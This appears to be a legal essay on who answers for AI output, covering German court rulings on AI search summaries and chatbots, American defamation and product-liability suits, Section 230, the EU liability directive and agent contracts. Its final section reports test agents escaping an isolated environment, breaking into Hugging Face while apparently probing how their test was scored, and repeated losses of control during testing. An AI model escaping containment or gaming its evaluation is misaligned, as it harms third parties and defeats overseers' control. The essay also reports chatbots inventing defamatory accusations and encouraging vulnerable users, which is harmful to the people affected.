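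German law gives such claimants two routes. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* explains them as direct and indirect interference with another's rights. A direct interferer has to answer for the content as its own. Courts have treated ordinary search engines as indirect interferers, which have to act only when someone tells them of an obvious violation. The Munich court treated Google as a direct interferer, on three main grounds.

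The court held Google responsible for the results partly because the AI overviews used their own words and structure. They answered the question, listed the features of the alleged scam under headings found in none of the sources, and advised readers what to do about it. Google had also introduced the AI and was the only party with influence over its algorithms.

The court gave more weight to the fact that the overviews made claims found in no source. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the disreputable companies or accused them of frequently switching between names. This seems to me the most persuasive of the three grounds, because a search engine that repeats a false accusation can point to whoever made it, and here no source had made the accusations.

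The court's remaining ground was that if Google were not the speaker, some victims would have no adequate remedy. The publishers could not sue the owners of the linked websites, who had never made the accusation, and a duty to remove only obvious violations would not protect victims of less obvious falsehoods. This is Roy's worry about speech without a speaker, used here as a reason for a court to assign one. It is a good reason for the law to treat Google as if it had made the statement, though it does not show that Google said anything in the ordinary sense.

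The court also had to explain why it was not following a 2018 ruling by the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest court for civil cases. In that ruling, the Federal Court protected search engines because the internet would be unusable without them. The Munich judges said that links already make the internet usable, and that an overview is merely convenient. This argument may become harder to maintain if people stop using the links.

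### Whether readers should have checked

Google argued that sensible users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court answered with a rule from press law that a newspaper is liable for a false headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the front page. The overview also made sense by itself, and nothing in it indicated that it might be unreliable. The judges added that if everyone had to check every overview against its sources, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it.

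The court left open whether Google has to check an overview before anyone complains, because these publishers had complained twice. Once it had notice, Google could have compared the text with the sources without contacting anyone, and the court refused to limit that duty to obvious violations. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's commentary, suggests that this may matter more to search companies in practice than the question of who was speaking. If Google had to check only after complaints, people would still be unprotected until they learned of false statements about them in an overview.

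The court treated the opening claim about dubious practices as an opinion, which German law protects even if it is unreasonable. Google lost on this claim mainly because the opinion rested on false facts. The court also gave the opinion less weight because an algorithm had produced it and it did not express any person's conviction. The court considered offering such a service chiefly a business activity and only secondarily a contribution to public debate.

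Google therefore has the duties of a speaker here, but somewhat less freedom than other speakers have. This is somewhat odd, because a press officer is allowed to write an opinion that she does not hold and that nobody at her company holds with any conviction. But the usual reason for protecting unreasonable opinions is that people should be free to speak their minds, and that reason is weak when nobody has formed the opinion.

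The publishers lost on two claims. One overview stated that they worked with a debt collection firm. The court did not consider this damaging enough to make Google prove it true, and the publishers had not shown it to be false. The publishers also asked the court to forbid the claim that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a disreputable way. Neither overview contained that sentence, and the court would not forbid a conclusion that readers might have drawn for themselves. It ordered Google to pay 80 per cent of the court costs and the publishers to pay the rest.

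The order is preliminary relief, which a court grants on limited evidence before any full trial. It bars Google from repeating the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, and awards the publishers no damages. Google had pointed out that the overviews no longer appeared, but it had given no binding promise, and nobody could rule out their return. Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026) reported on 12 June that the company would appeal.

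### The other German decisions

Four other German rulings from 2025 and 2026 deal with similar questions under different laws.

| Court and date | Disputed output | Branch of law | Who had to answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt, 10 September 2025 | AI Overview about a surgical procedure | Competition | Google, in principle | Claim failed because the text was not false in context |
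| Hamburg, 23 September 2025 | Post by the chatbot Grok that taxpayers fund the campaign group Campact | Personality rights | xAI, which develops Grok | Preliminary injunction |
| Hamm, 12 May 2026 | Chatbot's claim that two cosmetic doctors were qualified specialists | Unfair competition | The company whose website it was | Company must stop and pay €260 in costs |
| Munich, 28 May 2026 | AI Overviews accusing publishers of scams | Personality rights | Google | Injunction on most claims |
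| Berlin, 1 June 2026 | AI summaries naming imitations of branded perfumes | Trade marks and unfair competition | Not the search company | Injunction refused |

In the Frankfurt case, plastic surgeons objected to Google's summary of a penis enlargement procedure. PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons' AI Overview lawsuit* reports that the judges thought a false overview could unfairly obstruct other businesses, given Google's dominance in search. PPC Land later pointed out that the Munich publishers, unlike the surgeons, could point to a documented falsehood. In Hamburg, the falsehood was a single sentence about Campact's funding. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* notes that the sentence appeared in a post from Grok's own account on the social network X, so readers saw it under the product's name rather than below a list of other people's pages.

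The Hamm case is closest to *Moffatt*. A visitor to the website of Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company, asked its chatbot whether the company's directors, who call themselves Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said they were and offered the visitor an appointment. When asked further questions, it said the directors held two other specialist titles, neither of which exists in Germany. The directors are doctors but had never completed specialist training.

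Aesthetify argued that the answers did not come from any human decision. An outside firm had built the chatbot, the company had supplied it only with correct information, and nobody could tell why it had gone wrong. The court accepted that no human had decided on the particular answers but held that they were still the company's own conduct, because the company had decided to use the chatbot and had enough control over what it told people. The judges took as proof of that control how easily the company had the chatbot repaired after a complaint, with an instruction to answer neutrally and a filter that blocked the German word for a specialist. The repair shows that Aesthetify was the right party to order to stop the mistake, though not that it could have foreseen it.

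DLA Piper sees *Moffatt* and Hamm as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other content on a company's website. That seems right for a company's statements about itself, but less clearly so for a search engine's statements about other people.

### Berlin's different answer

Four days after the Munich judgment, LG Berlin II (2026) took nearly the opposite view of AI search summaries. A perfume distributor had asked the court to stop a search company from naming protected brands in answers to users who wanted "scent twins", cheaper perfumes that imitate well-known ones. The answers listed the imitations and linked to their sellers.

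To infringe a trade mark, a company has to use it in its own commercial communication and have some control over that use. The court found that the search company met neither condition. In its view, a reasonably attentive user sees that the company has only created a new format for search results and does not expect it to produce its own content. The court held that the content of the AI's answers depended on what third parties had published and on the patterns the AI recognised in it, and that the company did not direct the result.

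The outcomes are easier to reconcile than the reasoning. In the Berlin case, nobody complained that the AI had invented a fact. The imitations existed, their sellers did compare them with the brands, and the summaries repeated those comparisons. A court could hold a search company responsible for what its AI adds but not for what it accurately passes on, which would be consistent with both outcomes. Trade mark liability also depends on whether people would connect the search company with the perfumes, which is a different question from whether they would take a sentence as the company's statement.

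But the courts describe the same kind of product in incompatible ways. The Munich judges thought Google alone influenced the algorithms behind the answer, while the Berlin judges thought the search company had no decisive influence on the answer. Both descriptions are partly true, since a search company designs the system but does not choose the sentences. The Berlin court also said that its view of what users understand would hold even if the AI did not expressly refer to its sources. I find that hard to accept, because a user who can't see the sources can't tell a summary of other people's claims from an invention.

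Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach because each answer results from an interaction between a model, a user's question and outside sources, and because liability for every answer could lead companies to suppress too much. The first reason is weak, because a newspaper article also results from a reporter's questions and other people's answers, and the newspaper is still liable for it.

### What the Federal Court of Justice may decide

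German law does not allow appeals to the Federal Court of Justice in preliminary injunction proceedings, so the Munich and Berlin disputes can reach it only if someone brings a full action. The Hamm case was a full action. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the judgment was not final in June and the court had given permission to appeal.

If the case is appealed, much may depend on a 2021 Federal Court of Justice decision about software that assembled contracts from a customer's answers. The court held that the company offering the software was itself acting when the software produced a contract. But people had written the building blocks of those contracts in advance. The Hamm judges thought this difference unimportant because in both cases the software handled the request without human help. The higher court could disagree and hold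 that a company adopts only text that someone has written or approved.

A more recent ruling suggests that it won't. *Trust is not enough*, a commentary on the decision, explains that the court held a retailer responsible for misleading adverts that Google had created from the retailer's product data. The retailer could not escape liability on the grounds that it had not known about the adverts and had no influence on them, because it could have secured that influence when it made the agreement. Aesthetify likewise commissioned its chatbot and could have insisted on tests.

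Even a clear ruling would not settle everything, because the Hamm case is about unfair competition, and a different panel of the Federal Court of Justice hears cases about personality rights, the subject of the Munich dispute. Even if a company must answer for its chatbot's claims about its own doctors, a search engine operator might still argue that it provides a different kind of service.

### Fault and the reader in American defamation law

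The German orders are easier to obtain than damages because a court can order a party to stop interfering with someone's rights without finding that party at fault, as the Munich court expressly noted. Plaintiffs in American defamation suits usually seek money, and they have to prove more.

A defamation plaintiff has to show that a reasonable reader would have taken the words as stating facts about him, and that the publisher was at fault. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public officials have had to prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was. The Supreme Court later extended this rule to other public figures, and required private individuals to prove at least carelessness. It adopted these rules so that fear of being sued over an honest mistake would not silence newspapers.

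These rules assume that the publisher has a state of mind. A model has none that a court knows how to examine, and the people at the company have usually never seen the false statement. The plaintiff therefore has to argue that the company built or released the system carelessly, or that it learned about the falsehood and did nothing.

Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley published an early study of the problem, *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023). They took outputs that developers already test for, such as false accusations and instructions for weapons, and asked whether anyone would be liable for them under the law on defamation, speech that forms part of a crime, or wrongful death. They found many obstacles to liability and concluded that it often depends on technical details of a system's design. They argued against any blanket immunity, but warned courts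 to consider which designs their rulings would encourage.

*Walters v. OpenAI*, which a state court in Georgia decided in May 2025, faced most of these obstacles. In 2023 Fred Riehl, the editor of a gun website, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit and gave it a link to the complaint. ChatGPT warned him that it could not open links, then produced a summary in which the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Riehl doubted the accusation, found within about an hour and a half that it was false, and never published it.

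Walters sued OpenAI and lost before trial on several grounds, each sufficient on its own. The judge held that no reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the text as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings and what he already knew about the case. Walters had not shown what a careful developer would have done differently, and the judge refused to infer carelessness from OpenAI's releasing a system that everyone knew could make mistakes. She also treated Walters as a public figure, and he had not shown that OpenAI knew the statement was false. He had suffered no loss, because the only person who read the accusation had not believed it.

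The court could dismiss the claim without deciding who, if anyone, had accused Walters. It also treated known error rates more leniently than seemed right for the benefits office, which could be asked to justify the 2,000 wrong denials it expected each year. The judge had reason to be cautious, because any system that answers questions about people will sometimes be wrong. But if releasing a system with a known error rate is never careless in itself, a plaintiff has to identify a cheaper or safer design that the developer ignored, and the developer holds most of the evidence for that.

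### Disclaimers

The Georgia judge relied partly on OpenAI's warnings, while the Munich judges did not count users' supposed knowledge of AI in Google's favor. The facts explain much of this difference. In the Georgia case, Riehl had received a specific warning that ChatGPT could not open the link, and he had other information about the lawsuit. In the Munich case, Google's overviews began with "Yes" and carried no warning in the text.

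The courts' reasoning still leads to different conclusions about a general notice that AI can make mistakes. Under the Georgia court's reasoning, such a notice helps show that a reader would not take the answer as fact. Under the Munich court's, it should help very little, because a company can't promote a service as a source of answers and also say that nobody should believe them. The Munich view fits better with how people use these services. Someone who asks whether a shop is a scam wants to know whether to buy from it, and may go elsewhere after reading the first word of the answer.

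A disclaimer also affects the people who use an AI differently from the people it describes. A customer such as Moffatt can read the disclaimer and decide whether to rely on the answer. The Munich publishers never saw an overview before it reached their customers, so they had no chance to accept or refuse the risk. A warning protects them only if it stops readers from believing the accusation, and a court would do better to ask for evidence of that than to assume it.

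### Later suits

Several plaintiffs have since sued with facts that Walters lacked. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025 because its AI had falsely said he was at the Capitol riot of January 2021. He alleged that he had told Meta about the false claim months earlier and that it had kept appearing. A company that keeps a system running after such a complaint will find it much harder to plead ignorance. Meta settled in August 2025, so no court ruled on the argument. Starbuck sued Google that October over other accusations.

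Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview stating that the state's attorney general was suing Wolf River. The company alleged that customers had cancelled contracts as a result. Cancelled contracts can help a business show that readers believed a false statement and that it lost money because of it.

A Canadian case may test more directly who was speaking. In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) mentions a suit in Ontario by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac, whom Google's AI summary had falsely identified as a sex offender. Under Canadian defamation law, a plaintiff does not have to prove fault at the outset. He has to show that the defendant published damaging words about him to someone else. The defendant then has to justify or excuse them. Google would therefore have more reason to argue that it was not the publisher, and the court might have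 to decide whether it was.

### Section 230

American companies may have another defence in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. Someone defamed on a social network can therefore usually sue the person who posted the statement but not the network. The protection does not extend to information that the service itself was responsible, even "in part", for creating or developing.

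A company could argue that its model only recombines what other people wrote, in response to a user's request. Courts have accepted a similar argument for ordinary search. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), Google's preview of a search result ran two court listings together, so that "indecency with a child" appeared just before the name of a man whose own case involved no such offence. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google, whose preview gave a false impression but used only words from the source.

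A language model can produce new claims as well as shorten existing text. When ChatGPT accused Walters of embezzlement, no other person had provided that information, so it is hard to see whom Section 230 would treat as its provider. During a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that generated text would go beyond what the statute protects. Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, who wrote the statute decades earlier, have said that it does not cover generative AI. Such comments do not settle what the law means, and neither did *Walters*.

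On Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley's point about design, a system that finds and quotes a passage is close to an ordinary search engine, while one that answers from its training alone is not. An AI Overview lies between them. If it accurately summarises a defamatory blog post, the blogger provided the accusation, and Google has at least a plausible defence. If it adds an accusation that no source contains, the defence looks weak. This distinction would roughly reconcile the Munich and Berlin rulings, though neither court drew it with Section 230 in mind.

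Such a line might let a company reduce its risk by quoting sources word for word, even when a careful summary would have left out a doubtful accusation. Readers and the people discussed would both be worse off.

### Treating AI as the deployer's agent

Schneier and Sanders propose a simpler rule, under which the law would treat an AI system as the agent of whoever deploys it, as it treats an employee who acts for a company. A company is bound by a contract that an employee signs in its name, and Schneier sees no reason to let it choose which of an AI system's statements to honour. The rule would also cover purchases. Visa and OpenAI have announced that they will build agents that buy things for people, and customers will want to know who pays for an unwanted purchase.

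The proposal to treat AI systems as agents explains *Moffatt* and Hamm well, but neither court needed it. Both treated the chatbot as part of the equipment a company uses to communicate. In American law, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary by legal scholars, holds that a computer program cannot be an agent and is only an instrument of the person who uses it. This suggests that calling the system an agent adds less than it seems to. It does little to undermine the result, since a company can be responsible for its instruments. California has even barred defendants from pleading that an AI system caused harm autonomously.

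Comparing chatbots to employees also does not settle the question of fault. An employer is normally liable because the employee was careless. A court could judge a chatbot's answer as if a person in the same job had written it, and a human researcher who accused a publisher of fraud based on an article about someone else would certainly be careless. This approach would help a private plaintiff such as Wolf River Electric, but not a public figure in the United States, who has to prove that someone knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. An employee's knowledge can count against the employer, but a court may be unwilling to say that a model knows anything. For public figures, a duty to act on complaints would probably achieve more than treating chatbots like employees.

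A more practical objection is the cost of liability. Schneier calculates that an error rate of 10 per cent, at more than five trillion Google searches a year, would mean 16,000 false summaries every second. That assumes every search produces a summary, so the true figure must be lower, and most errors defame nobody. But a company that had to pay for every harmful error might refuse to answer any question about a living person or a small business, including questions from people trying to avoid a real scam. Schneier accepts that liability might make some current uses of AI agents commercially unattractive, but thinks better accuracy would justify losing them. The Munich injunction is a milder remedy, because it makes Google pay only if it repeats claims that a court has already examined.

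It can also be hard to say who the deployer is. Google built its overviews and shows them to the public, so it is clearly their deployer. But Aesthetify hired a firm to build its chatbot, and that firm may have used another company's model. Under the proposal, the visitor who read about the non-existent specialists would hold Aesthetify responsible, which is sensible because it is the only one of the three companies she has heard of. Aesthetify could then try to recover its costs from the firm it hired, but the outcome would depend on their contract, and a small business buying a chatbot may have little say over its terms.

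## Liability for harmful advice and for the actions of AI agents

The publishers in Munich needed a court to decide whose statement an AI summary was. A person who follows a chatbot's advice and ends up in hospital can sometimes avoid that question by arguing that the chatbot is a defective product, since such a claim doesn't depend on what the manufacturer meant to say. But advice consists of words, and American courts treat most words very differently from physical products. AI agents add another difficulty because they can take harmful actions that nobody requested.

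### Product, service or speech

Suppose a chatbot tells a man to take a tablet twice a day when he should take it once, and he becomes seriously ill. If a court treats the chatbot as a product, then under strict liability he does not have to prove that the company was careless. He has to prove that the product's design or warnings were defective and that the defect injured him. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits.

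If the court treats the chatbot as a service, he has to prove negligence. He must show that the company owed him a duty of care, that it did less than a careful company would, and that this failure caused his illness. He would therefore need evidence of what a careful company does, which Mark Walters lacked in his defamation suit against OpenAI.

If the court treats the advice as speech, the company can invoke the First Amendment. *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals case, shows how much this can matter. Two people had picked wild mushrooms with the help of an encyclopedia of mushrooms and became so ill that both needed liver transplants. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check whether they were true. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them much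 like a compass. It also suggested that software might count as a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed to produce. A chatbot that identifies mushrooms from photographs resembles both the encyclopedia and the compass in some ways.

| How the court treats the advice | What the claimant must prove | Whom she can usually sue | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a product | A defect that caused the injury | The maker, the sellers and the supplier of a defective component | Separating the design from the words |
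| A service | A duty of care, carelessness and resulting injury | Whoever provided the service | Showing what a careful provider would have done |
| Speech | That the words fall outside constitutional protection, and every element of the claim | The speaker or publisher | Strong protection for speech, and doubt about who is speaking |

Claimants usually plead several legal theories together. In *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (Tech Justice Law, 2026), for example, the plaintiff alleges strict liability, negligence and unfair competition, and names three OpenAI entities and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants. According to a commentary in the National Law Review, courts in different places are likely to disagree for years about whether chatbots are products or services.

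### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself that February after months of conversations with the service's companion characters. She also sued the company's two founders and Google, which had since hired them and licensed the company's technology.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, allowed most of the case to proceed. She accepted that the company could raise its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She wrote that the company had not explained why words that a language model strings together are speech. Her phrase is close to Bender and colleagues', but she was ruling on the arguments before her, not on what language models can do.

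Conway treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for complaints about the ideas its characters expressed. She also let Garcia pursue Google as the supplier of a component. A missing age check is clearly a matter of design, but other features are harder to classify. Training a model to be warm and agreeable is a design choice, but users experience it only through the sentences the model produces. If a court excluded every complaint about those sentences, claimants could say little about the feature that may have caused most of the harm.

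No higher court will decide the point in this case, because Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. A settlement sets no precedent, as the technology site AI Productivity notes, so the ruling remains one trial judge's preliminary view. Character.AI had by then stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters, but it never had to explain to a jury why it had designed the service as it did.

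### The suits against OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16 when he killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal post, explains that the parents rely on strict liability and call ChatGPT a defective product that was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. They allege in the *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint* that ChatGPT "wasn't just providing information" but was building a relationship with their son while drawing him away from the people who supported him. This allegation makes their claim less like one against a book, which does not reply to its reader or encourage him to keep talking.

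OpenAI denied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had caused Raine's death. It argued that he had misused the service in breach of its terms, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Either side could use that number as evidence, because it suggests both that the safeguards often worked and that the system kept producing warnings about a boy in danger while the conversation continued.

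Other families filed similar suits in several counties, alleging that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve of the suits (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026), and one San Francisco court now handles the cases together (Tech Justice Law, *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP*). By 1 December 2026 there were 33 cases (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes families who are still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible.

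Causation may be harder to prove in these cases than a defect. Many of the users were already unwell, and American courts have often treated suicide as the person's own act rather than the legal result of someone else's earlier wrong. The plaintiffs have more evidence than most families do after a suicide, because long conversation records show what ChatGPT produced and when. But the records cannot show what would have happened if the replies had been different.

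A few suits concern people whom a user harmed. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. His estate sued in federal court. OpenAI asked the judge to halt the case because a state court was already hearing a similar one, but Courthouse News reports that the judge refused in April 2026. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that the state case concerns the mother's death and the federal case the son's. OpenAI might therefore be liable for one death and not the other, based on the same conversations.

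Adams had not asked ChatGPT for anything, so nobody had assured her of anything, and she was in the same position as the man who overheard the pharmacist. A victim like her needs a legal theory that does not require her to have relied on the advice. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, describes a woman's suit over a ChatGPT user who harassed and threatened her. One of her claims is negligent entrustment, which courts apply when someone lends a car to a driver he knows is drunk. For that claim, she must show that OpenAI knew, or should have known, that this user was dangerous.

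In a Florida case about the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The plaintiff, whose husband died in the attack, replies that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports. It is unclear what OpenAI knew, because the gunman's messages were on its servers but perhaps no employee had read them. If the law treated a company as knowing only what its staff had read, the company would do best to read as little as possible. But a duty to read everything would require OpenAI to monitor hundreds of millions of private conversations.

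State governments have sued OpenAI on different grounds. Florida sued in June 2026 over deceptive practices and public nuisance, and its Department of Legal Affairs wants Altman to be held personally liable. Eight more states sued on 14 October. The main charge in these suits is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). This largely avoids the debate about whether a chatbot's output is speech and whose speech it is, because people at OpenAI wrote the safety claims and the company published them, so it can clearly be held responsible for them.

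### Advice that requires a licence

Doctors and lawyers need a licence to advise people, and a regulator can take it away, so the person giving the advice has something to lose. People ask chatbots the same questions, although a chatbot cannot hold a licence.

Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) concerns a man whom ChatGPT allegedly misdiagnosed repeatedly. He alleges that it convinced him that seeing a doctor was unnecessary and might kill him, although OpenAI had told the public that its safeguards would recognise medical crises and encourage people to get help. His complaint does not depend on showing that ChatGPT was practising medicine, because a careless adviser can be liable with or without a licence.

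In March 2026, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in a federal court in Illinois, alleging that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence. A woman had settled her disability claim with the insurer and then used ChatGPT to try to reopen it. The insurer had to pay lawyers to respond to her filings. Licensing rules exist mainly to protect clients from incompetent advisers, so the insurer is asking the court to extend that protection to the client's opponent.

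Regulators have mostly targeted AI products that pose as licensed professionals. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission finalised an order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000. The company had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its output was as good as a lawyer's. California now forbids AI companies from suggesting that a chatbot's health advice comes from a licensed professional. Illinois went further in August 2025 and banned AI therapy, though licensed therapists may still use AI for supporting tasks. A ban protects people from bad advice, but it may leave those who cannot afford a therapist without any advice.

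Providers also try to limit their liability through their terms of service. Under OpenAI's 2025 terms, users were not to rely on output as "a substitute for professional advice", the service came without warranties, and the company's liability was capped at the greater of $100 or the amount the user had paid over the previous year. OpenAI's usage policies also prohibited tailored legal or medical advice unless a licensed professional was involved.

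Such terms help most against claims for lost money. American courts generally do not let the seller of a new product use a disclaimer to escape strict liability for physical injury, and California does not enforce terms that excuse a company's own fraud or wilful harm. People such as Suzanne Adams never agreed to the terms. The terms may still influence a jury, because a user who ignored a clear warning may bear part of the fault.

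### California's AB 316

Since January 2026, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The law applies equally to the company that built a model and a small business that uses it.

The bill addressed a defence that hardly anyone had tried. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an earlier version, found no case in which the defence had succeeded and gave only one example of an attempt, by Air Canada. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, both business groups, did not argue for the defence, but they worried that the bill would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The final law includes a clause, added after that version, that lets defendants present evidence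 about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

Suppose a clinic lets an AI agent manage its appointments, and the agent cancels a patient's urgent scan. Her tumour goes unnoticed for six months. If she sues, the clinic may not say that the agent cancelled the scan on its own and that the clinic is therefore not responsible. The clinic may still say that:

- the delay made no difference, because the tumour was already untreatable;
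- a careful clinic could not have foreseen the cancellation;
- the software company had hidden a known fault;
- the patient ignored three messages asking her to rebook.

She still has to prove that the clinic owed her a duty, that it was careless and that its carelessness harmed her. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, told the committee that the law does not make it easier for plaintiffs to prove their cases.

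The forbidden argument, "the agent did it, not us", relies on much the same facts as the permitted one, "nobody could have known that the agent would do it", and a skilled lawyer will recast the first as the second. The law therefore removes the crudest version of the responsibility gap from California's courts but leaves Matthias's version, which was about prediction and control. The argument from foresight should weaken with each incident that becomes public, because a clinic that has read of similar cancellations elsewhere will find it harder to say that it could not have foreseen this one.

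### The European directive

The European Union has answered the product question through legislation. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 rules, so for some years two similar chatbots may fall under different laws.

The directive counts software as a product, including AI systems and software used over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software not supplied commercially. The injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider its ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer that still controls the software through updates generally cannot escape liability by showing that the defect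 appeared after the sale. It also cannot exclude its liability in its contract terms.

Two rules help claimants who cannot see inside a system. Once the claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and it presumes a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The company can then try to rebut this presumption. Manufacturers still have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence.

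The directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, and it excludes property and data used only for professional purposes. It does not cover purely financial loss, or discrimination and breaches of privacy by themselves. The benefits claimant could not use it to recover her rent money, and it would not cover Moffatt's fare or the harm to the Munich publishers' reputation.

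The directive says that information is not a product, which leaves the status of chatbots uncertain. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled on printed advice in *VI v Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper column recommended treating aching joints with grated horseradish and mistakenly told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service unrelated to the properties of the printed paper.

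A company whose chatbot gives the same advice will cite the horseradish case. But the newspaper only carried a columnist's words, whereas a chatbot is designed to produce answers. If it reliably turns minutes into hours, the software looks faulty, just as a calculator would be if it got arithmetic wrong. The company's argument is stronger if the chatbot accurately quoted the newspaper. The directive's text supports either reading, so courts will have to decide.

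In 2022 the Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive, a companion law for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. It could have helped people with financial losses or discrimination claims. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. People with such claims now depend mostly on national law, which varies by country. A job applicant wrongly rejected by an AI system may have to prove whose carelessness caused the rejection, without the help that the Product Liability Directive gives to people injured by products.

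### When an agent makes a contract

Contract law addressed programs that act for people long before language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every American state has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Under the act, two such programs can form a binding contract even if no person knew the terms. The drafters anticipated programs that learn from experience and expected courts to interpret the definition accordingly. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 adds that the electronic agent's action must be legally attributable to the person it binds.

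If a restaurant owner tells an AI agent to buy flour and it orders 40 sacks, she therefore owes the price of 40 sacks. She owes it even if she never saw the order, because she chose to buy without looking. The seller cannot know what she told the agent, so it is fair that she bears the risk of vague instructions. The act does protect a person who makes a slip while dealing with somebody else's program. If she types 400 instead of 40 on a website that gives her no chance to correct the order, she can cancel it, provided she acts promptly and returns the goods.

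Mistakes by the agent itself are harder to judge. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered cryptocurrency trades that two parties' programs had made at about 250 times the market price, and that the exchange had then reversed. A party can sometimes escape a contract if the other side knew about its mistake, but no human knew of any mistake when the programs traded. The majority therefore asked what the programmer had known and intended when he wrote the program that profited. It found that he had not set out to exploit anyone's mistake, so the exchange had breached its contract by reversing the trades.

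That method suits a program that follows fixed rules. If a language model negotiated the price, a court has little to examine, because nobody wrote down what the model should do with an absurd offer. A United Nations model law on automated contracting, adopted in 2024, includes an optional rule for this problem. It lets a party disown an automated action that it could not reasonably have expected, if the other side knew or should have known this. The rule would protect an airline from a customer who talks its chatbot into selling a flight to Tokyo for one euro, but it would not protect the restaurant owner from an ordinary bill for 40 sacks.

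All these rules attribute an agent's act to a person because they put the agent to work for a purpose, such as buying flour. The rules do not establish who is liable when an agent does something outside any task that a person wanted done.

### When no one ordered the act

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack another company, and OpenAI learned of the break-in from Hugging Face.

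California sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers the community at large. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company's public assurances about containment were misleading.

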